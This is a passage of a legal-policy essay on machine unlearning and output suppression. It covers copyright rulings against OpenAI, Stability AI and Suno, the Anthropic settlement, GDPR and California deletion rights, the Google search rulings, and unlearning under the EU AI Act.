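LG München I ruled in November 2025 that the parameters did contain copies of the lyrics. The judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were spread across the parameters as probabilities, with no separate record of them. They compared this to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but still counts as a copy of the music. In their view, the parameters can contain a copy even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. On memorisation they cited a paper by Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who also co-wrote the unlearning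 paper.

The court issued one injunction against copies in the model and another against copies in the outputs, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. A filter could help only with the second injunction. Further training that hides the lyrics would probably not satisfy the first either, if an expert with full access to the model could still extract them.

But the injunction doesn't require full removal either. The judges accepted that an EU exception for text and data mining can cover analysing works for patterns such as syntax and word choice. They objected because the model's parameters contained whole lyrics. A model that had learned something about rhyme from the songs, but no longer contained any of them, would presumably comply with the injunction on the model. The injunction's goal lies between removal and suppression, so it doesn't clearly fit Cooper and colleagues' distinction.

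Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by treating incidental memorisation as copying, and so undermined the purpose of the exception. This objection is hard to defend for lyrics that anyone could get by asking for them. It is stronger against the judges' remark about full access to the parameters, which they didn't need to make in order to decide the case.

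A week earlier, a High Court judge in London had decided in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. The photo agency Getty had accused Stability AI of using its pictures to train the model. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of a connection to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The court still had to decide whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model. The judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). She considered it "of no relevance" that developing the model had involved copying the pictures, according to Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights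 from Stability AI v Getty*.

Suppression was enough for Stability in practice. Blocking the prompts ended the dispute over outputs, although no court assessed how well the block worked. The judge found no copy in the model, so Stability had nothing to remove from it.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, GEMA proved that the chatbot could reproduce particular lyrics. In London, Getty acknowledged that the weights did not store its pictures, as Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI the key intellectual property issues* notes. The judges also applied different statutes. A model can memorise some works and not others, so a London judge with proof of memorised lyrics might have reached a different result.

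Both cases have gone to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point of law was "novel and important". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich case is before the city's higher regional court. Neither appeal court seems to have ruled by early December 2026.

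The Munich regional court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose software generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists memorisation in the model among the four infringements the court found. The order in LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno to copy the songs for training in the United States. Neither a filter nor erasing memorised songs after training can satisfy that part of the order, because the prohibited copying happens before either step.

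US courts could rule either way on whether a model is itself an infringing copy. Cooper and colleagues report that judges had so far rejected claims that generative models are themselves derivative works. But the US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive a work, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device", which is close to the Munich test. The Act also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. If the copy is in the model's parameters and nobody can separate it out, destroying the copy could mean destroying the model.

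### What companies have had to do

The largest settlement so far dealt with stored files rather than models. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a federal judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The terms the parties proposed that September required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from pirate libraries and any copies. They didn't require it to retrain or delete any model, and they left authors free to sue over infringing outputs. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

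This remedy avoids the technical problems of unlearning, because a company can delete a file. It also fit the judge's ruling reasonably well, since the judge condemned the pirated library and not the training. An author who objects to the training itself gets money from the settlement, but the book still influences any model trained on it.

No court seems to have ordered unlearning by name in a copyright case yet. OpenAI told LG München I that current research offered no way to unlearn a specific text, but the judges still refused it a six-month grace period. They reasoned that OpenAI had known about the problem since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. They added that it could instead buy a licence, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

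Companies also replace models faster than courts decide cases. Stability had retired every version of Stable Diffusion at issue by the December 2025 hearing in London. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany more than six months before the Munich judgment, though GPT-4o was still part of the case. Leaving a song out of the next model costs little extra if the company can find all the copies.

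## Unlearning as a response to privacy requests

A music publisher may be satisfied if its song is left out of the next model, but someone whose home address appears in a chatbot's answers cannot reasonably wait that long. Privacy law also sets deadlines. Under the GDPR, a company normally has one month to answer a deletion request and can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous.

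Cooper and colleagues distinguish three things a person making a privacy request may want: for the company to delete her data from the training set and the model, for the model to stop repeating her details, or for it to stop revealing what it infers about her. Removal serves the first aim, and suppression serves the other two.

### Finding the data and hiding it

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her pictures from the training data of an image generator. Cooper et al. ask whether the company should delete only pictures of her alone, or also family photos, or even pictures where she is in the background. Deletion laws tend to cover clearly bounded data, such as everything tied to one user account. Training sets usually have no labels linking data to a person, so the company has to search for her pictures with tools that make mistakes.

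Finding a person's photos is harder than deciding which ones to remove. Deleting a family photo from a training set doesn't affect the family's own copy, and a very large dataset can spare it. If a woman appears in 200 of a billion pictures of faces, a face recognition program might find 99% of the pictures of her and wrongly match one in 100,000 of the others. It would then return 198 pictures of her and about 10,000 of strangers. The company could delete them all and lose only 0.001% of its data, but it would still have missed two pictures of her. It would also have scanned a billion pictures to find one person, and many of the other people in them might object to that.

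Like a filter for Spiderman, a filter for Susan's phone number must recognise what it blocks, so the company may have to keep the number to hide it. Cooper and colleagues mention an older example, in which Facebook asked people to upload their own intimate images so it could find and block copies.

The company can reduce this problem by having the filter store a hash, a scrambled code computed from the number, instead of the number itself. The filter would then compare that hash with the hash of any number the chatbot is about to print. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because a thief could compute the hashes of all 10 million possible numbers within seconds. The company would have to mix in a secret key and store the key elsewhere. Even then, the filter would miss a number spelled out in words. Still, companies already keep a little data about people in order to leave them alone, such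 as lists of those who refuse marketing calls.

Inferences about a person need different treatment depending on whether they are saved or could be generated by a model. If a company used a model to guess that a woman is ill and saved the guess in her file, it can delete that record. If the model could make the same guess again from a new prompt, Cooper and colleagues consider suppressing the output more suitable. They add that even a wrong guess may violate her privacy.

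A model may make a false statement that has no source in its training data. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had told a man he had murdered two of his children. Presumably no training document made that claim, so there was nothing to put in a forget set. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data corrected, but Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out in *Forget Me Not?* (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026) that a model has no single field to edit. A developer would have to train it further on the correct information, and the false answer could still return.

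### Whether deletion rights reach the model

Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data, so it applies to a trained model only if the model contains some. Machine learning researchers often assume that trained models do. Cooper and colleagues call this interpretation "very much up for debate", and European regulators have disagreed about it.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. On this view, a person can demand changes to a chatbot's output but has no claim concerning the underlying model.

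The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position that December in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data from it or obtain the data through queries. Regulators must consider every means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to a model that passes this test, so Article 17 gives nobody a claim against it. If a model fails and the developer trained it unlawfully, a regulator can go as far as ordering the developer to delete it.

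The Board's test, like the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics, falls between removal and suppression. It doesn't require full removal, since a model can pass even if a person's records influenced it. But a filter will rarely be enough for a model that people can download, because they can attack the parameters directly. Passing is also hard to prove, because a company would have to show that extraction is very unlikely for everyone in its training data, and attacks often recover "forgotten" facts from models that pass ordinary tests.

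Later proposals accept suppression as a fallback when removal would be too burdensome, but don't treat the two as equivalent. In February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, advised companies to consider retraining where that isn't disproportionate, and otherwise accepted filters that the company can show to be effective. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar rule for stray sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer finds in a training set or model. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

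Cooper and colleagues make a small mistake about the California Consumer Privacy Act. They write that businesses have "45 business days" to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. The statute allows 45 days, with one extension of another 45, and the state's regulations specify calendar days. Forty-five business days is 63 calendar days, so the paper overstates the initial deadline by 40%. The correct figure strengthens their argument because it leaves less time for retraining.

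A more serious obstacle is that California's deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Someone who typed her address into a chatbot has a much better claim than someone whose address a developer copied from another person's website. California law is clearer than European law on whether a model can contain personal information. Since January 2025, its definition of personal information has expressly included information in AI systems that can output it. But the person may still have no right to make the company delete that information.

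### The Google rulings

Cooper and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice as a precedent for suppression. In their account, the court required Google to hide certain information from users in the relevant countries but not necessarily to delete it from storage.

The dispute was about where Google had to hide links. France's regulator wanted them hidden on every version of the search engine worldwide. The court held that EU law required this only on the versions for member states, along with measures to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching the links through other versions. The court was not asked whether Google had to erase anything from its storage, so the ruling is weak evidence that hiding data can replace deleting it.

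The court's 2014 ruling in Google Spain supports the point better. A Spanish man complained that searching his name brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The court held that Google could have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even where the newspaper may lawfully keep the pages online. The pages could still appear in searches for other words, so the court accepted suppressing one kind of output while leaving the underlying information in place.

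Hutson and colleagues cite paragraph 93 of the same judgment for the stricter idea that erasure means making data inaccessible and preventing further processing. But that paragraph is actually about how data that were initially accurate and lawful to process can become unlawful to process over time.

A search index is only partly comparable to a model. The judges in 2014 worried that searching a name gives anyone a structured profile of the person. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about the person provides such a profile even more directly, so the reasons for suppressing search results also apply to its output. The reasons for leaving the stored information alone apply less well, because the newspaper had its own legal grounds for publishing, while an AI company that trained on the page has to defend its own use of it. Google can also remove a particular link from a particular search every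 time, but a model can express the same fact in countless ways.

### Four questions and three complaints

In the 2024 version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues reduced the problem to whether removal and suppression are each necessary for the policy goal, and whether each is sufficient. The answers differ a great deal between complaints.

| Complaint | Removal necessary? | Removal sufficient? | Suppression necessary? | Suppression sufficient? |
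|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trained on her data without consent | Yes, if the law reaches the model | Yes, if the company finds all the data | No | No |
| A chatbot gives out her phone number | Not always | Usually, if the company finds every copy | Yes, at least until removal | Perhaps, if the model stays on the company's servers |
| The training data included imagery that is illegal to hold | Yes | No | Yes | No |

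A complaint about consent depends partly on when the person refused. If she never agreed and the company had no other legal ground, the training was unlawful. If she agreed and later withdrew consent, the earlier training remains lawful under the GDPR, and the dispute is about whether running the model still uses her data. Many developers don't ask for consent and rely instead on "legitimate interests", another legal ground in the GDPR, which gives her a right to object.

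Removing a person's phone number from the training data usually works, since a model retrained without it could only guess the number. But removal won't help if the chatbot can search the web and the number is still on a public page. The person would then need the website to take the number down, or a filter to block it from the chatbot's output.

Illegal imagery is the clearest case for using both removal and suppression. In 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train some versions of Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. A developer must delete such files whatever happens to the model. Cooper et al. argue that removal from the model may also be necessary, since the law forbids training on the material. But a model trained only on lawful images might still combine what it learned into something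 illegal, so suppression is necessary too. Suppression is hard to test because producing the images may itself be a crime.

The questions help rule out the wrong remedy, such as offering a filter to someone who objects to the training. They help less in deciding how much suppression is enough, because calling it "sufficient" requires a judgement about how often it may fail and how much harm a failure does.

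### Reasonable best efforts

When judging how a company handled a privacy request, Cooper and colleagues propose, regulators should require reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results. A company that did its best to remove the data and suppress related outputs wouldn't face "massive fines" if the model still produced something similar. The regulator would look at how the company responded to the problem, and could also examine how hard the data are to extract, for example through red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

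A standard short of perfection seems unavoidable, because no suppression method is guaranteed to work. A regulator who insisted on perfection would have to ban most generative models or ignore the rule.

But weak fixes could meet the standard. About half of the 2024 paper's authors listed Google or Microsoft as an affiliation, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule. Effort is also easier to document than results, since a company can run an unlearning program and file a report whether or not the data are gone. Feasibility also depends on the developer's earlier choices. A company that trains one enormous model, with no way to isolate anyone's data, can later argue truthfully that removal is infeasible.

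Hutson and colleagues accept Cooper and colleagues' critique and also warn of an "illusion of compliance". They thank Cooper and Lee for their support, so they aren't entirely independent. They want regulators to use unlearning as a partial remedy proportionate to the harm, alongside algorithmic disgorgement, which means ordering a company to delete a whole model.

The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered disgorgement. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models built from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required the makers of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy models trained on children's data and pay $1.5 million. This remedy reliably takes away what the company gained, but it would be extreme to destroy a large language model because one person's data, among billions of examples, was unlawful.

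Hutson et al. therefore suggest orders that require a company to remove the data if it can and delete the model if it can't. That would answer the objection about earlier choices, because a developer who made removal impossible would lose the model. The orders would also require companies to keep records of each deletion and track down models derived from the original, such as smaller ones trained to copy it.

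Hutson and colleagues agree with Cooper and colleagues that unlearning is only one tool among several, and they also think regulators might accept reasonable efforts. They disagree mainly about suppression. Cooper and colleagues think it is often the more relevant goal and may satisfy some legal duties. Hutson and colleagues hold that suppression alone cannot satisfy a duty to erase, and that strict compliance requires structural removal or methods with a certified guarantee.

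This strictness makes their proportionate remedy hard to apply to the largest models. They concede that unlearning at that scale "may be more theoretical than practical", so a strict order would leave a company little choice but to retrain or delete the model. They present methods that need less computation as a middle ground, including the Harry Potter experiment, which took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. But that experiment did not guarantee removal. The remedy is more realistic for small models like Everalbum's.

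Hutson and colleagues recommend training on separate shards partly because an auditor can repeat the retraining and confirm that the parameters match. But they acknowledge that an attacker who has the model's old and new versions can compare them to detect whose data the company deleted. In research they cite, such comparisons sometimes identified people more reliably than attacks on the original model alone. A deletion request could therefore expose the person who made it, unless the company keeps the old version secret or adds noise to the new one.

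### Unlearning under the EU AI Act

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, respond to the doubts about privacy by setting the GDPR aside and looking for uses of unlearning under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. They find six possible uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data), limiting other risky outputs, and complying with copyright law.

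Some of these uses, such as improving accuracy, are easier than meeting a deletion request. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model learned from mislabeled scans. The developer wants to undo their effect, but nobody has a right to have every trace of them erased. If the model becomes accurate enough, the unlearning has worked. Finding only some of the bad scans may be enough, although Marino and colleagues note research suggesting that partial removal can backfire.

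Using unlearning to protect confidentiality is closer to privacy and has the same kind of problem as a deletion request. Removing some people's records can make others' easier to detect, which researchers call the "onion effect" because taking off one layer exposes the next. In Marino and colleagues' reading, a developer who breaks the Act's rules on the quality of training data must fix the dataset, and neither unlearning nor any other change to the model will correct the violation.

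Marino and colleagues agree with Cooper and colleagues that today's unlearning methods often fall short of what the law requires, and that each legal use needs its own test. But they call on researchers and lawmakers to close the gaps, while Cooper and colleagues advise policymakers to lower their expectations.

The two papers also define unlearning differently. Marino and colleagues include any method that changes the model's parameters, even further training, and exclude filters. They call what they exclude "output suppression" in Cooper and colleagues' sense, but that term also covers further training that only hides an answer. A model trained to reply "I don't know" could therefore count as unlearned for Marino and colleagues but only as suppressed for Cooper and colleagues.

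None of this helps someone whose address appears in a chatbot's answers, since developers who handle personal data must still obey the GDPR. But the AI Act suggests a way to tighten the "reasonable best efforts" standard. It requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. A privacy regulator who applied both conditions would ask how hard the company tried and how much of the person's data an attacker can still extract.
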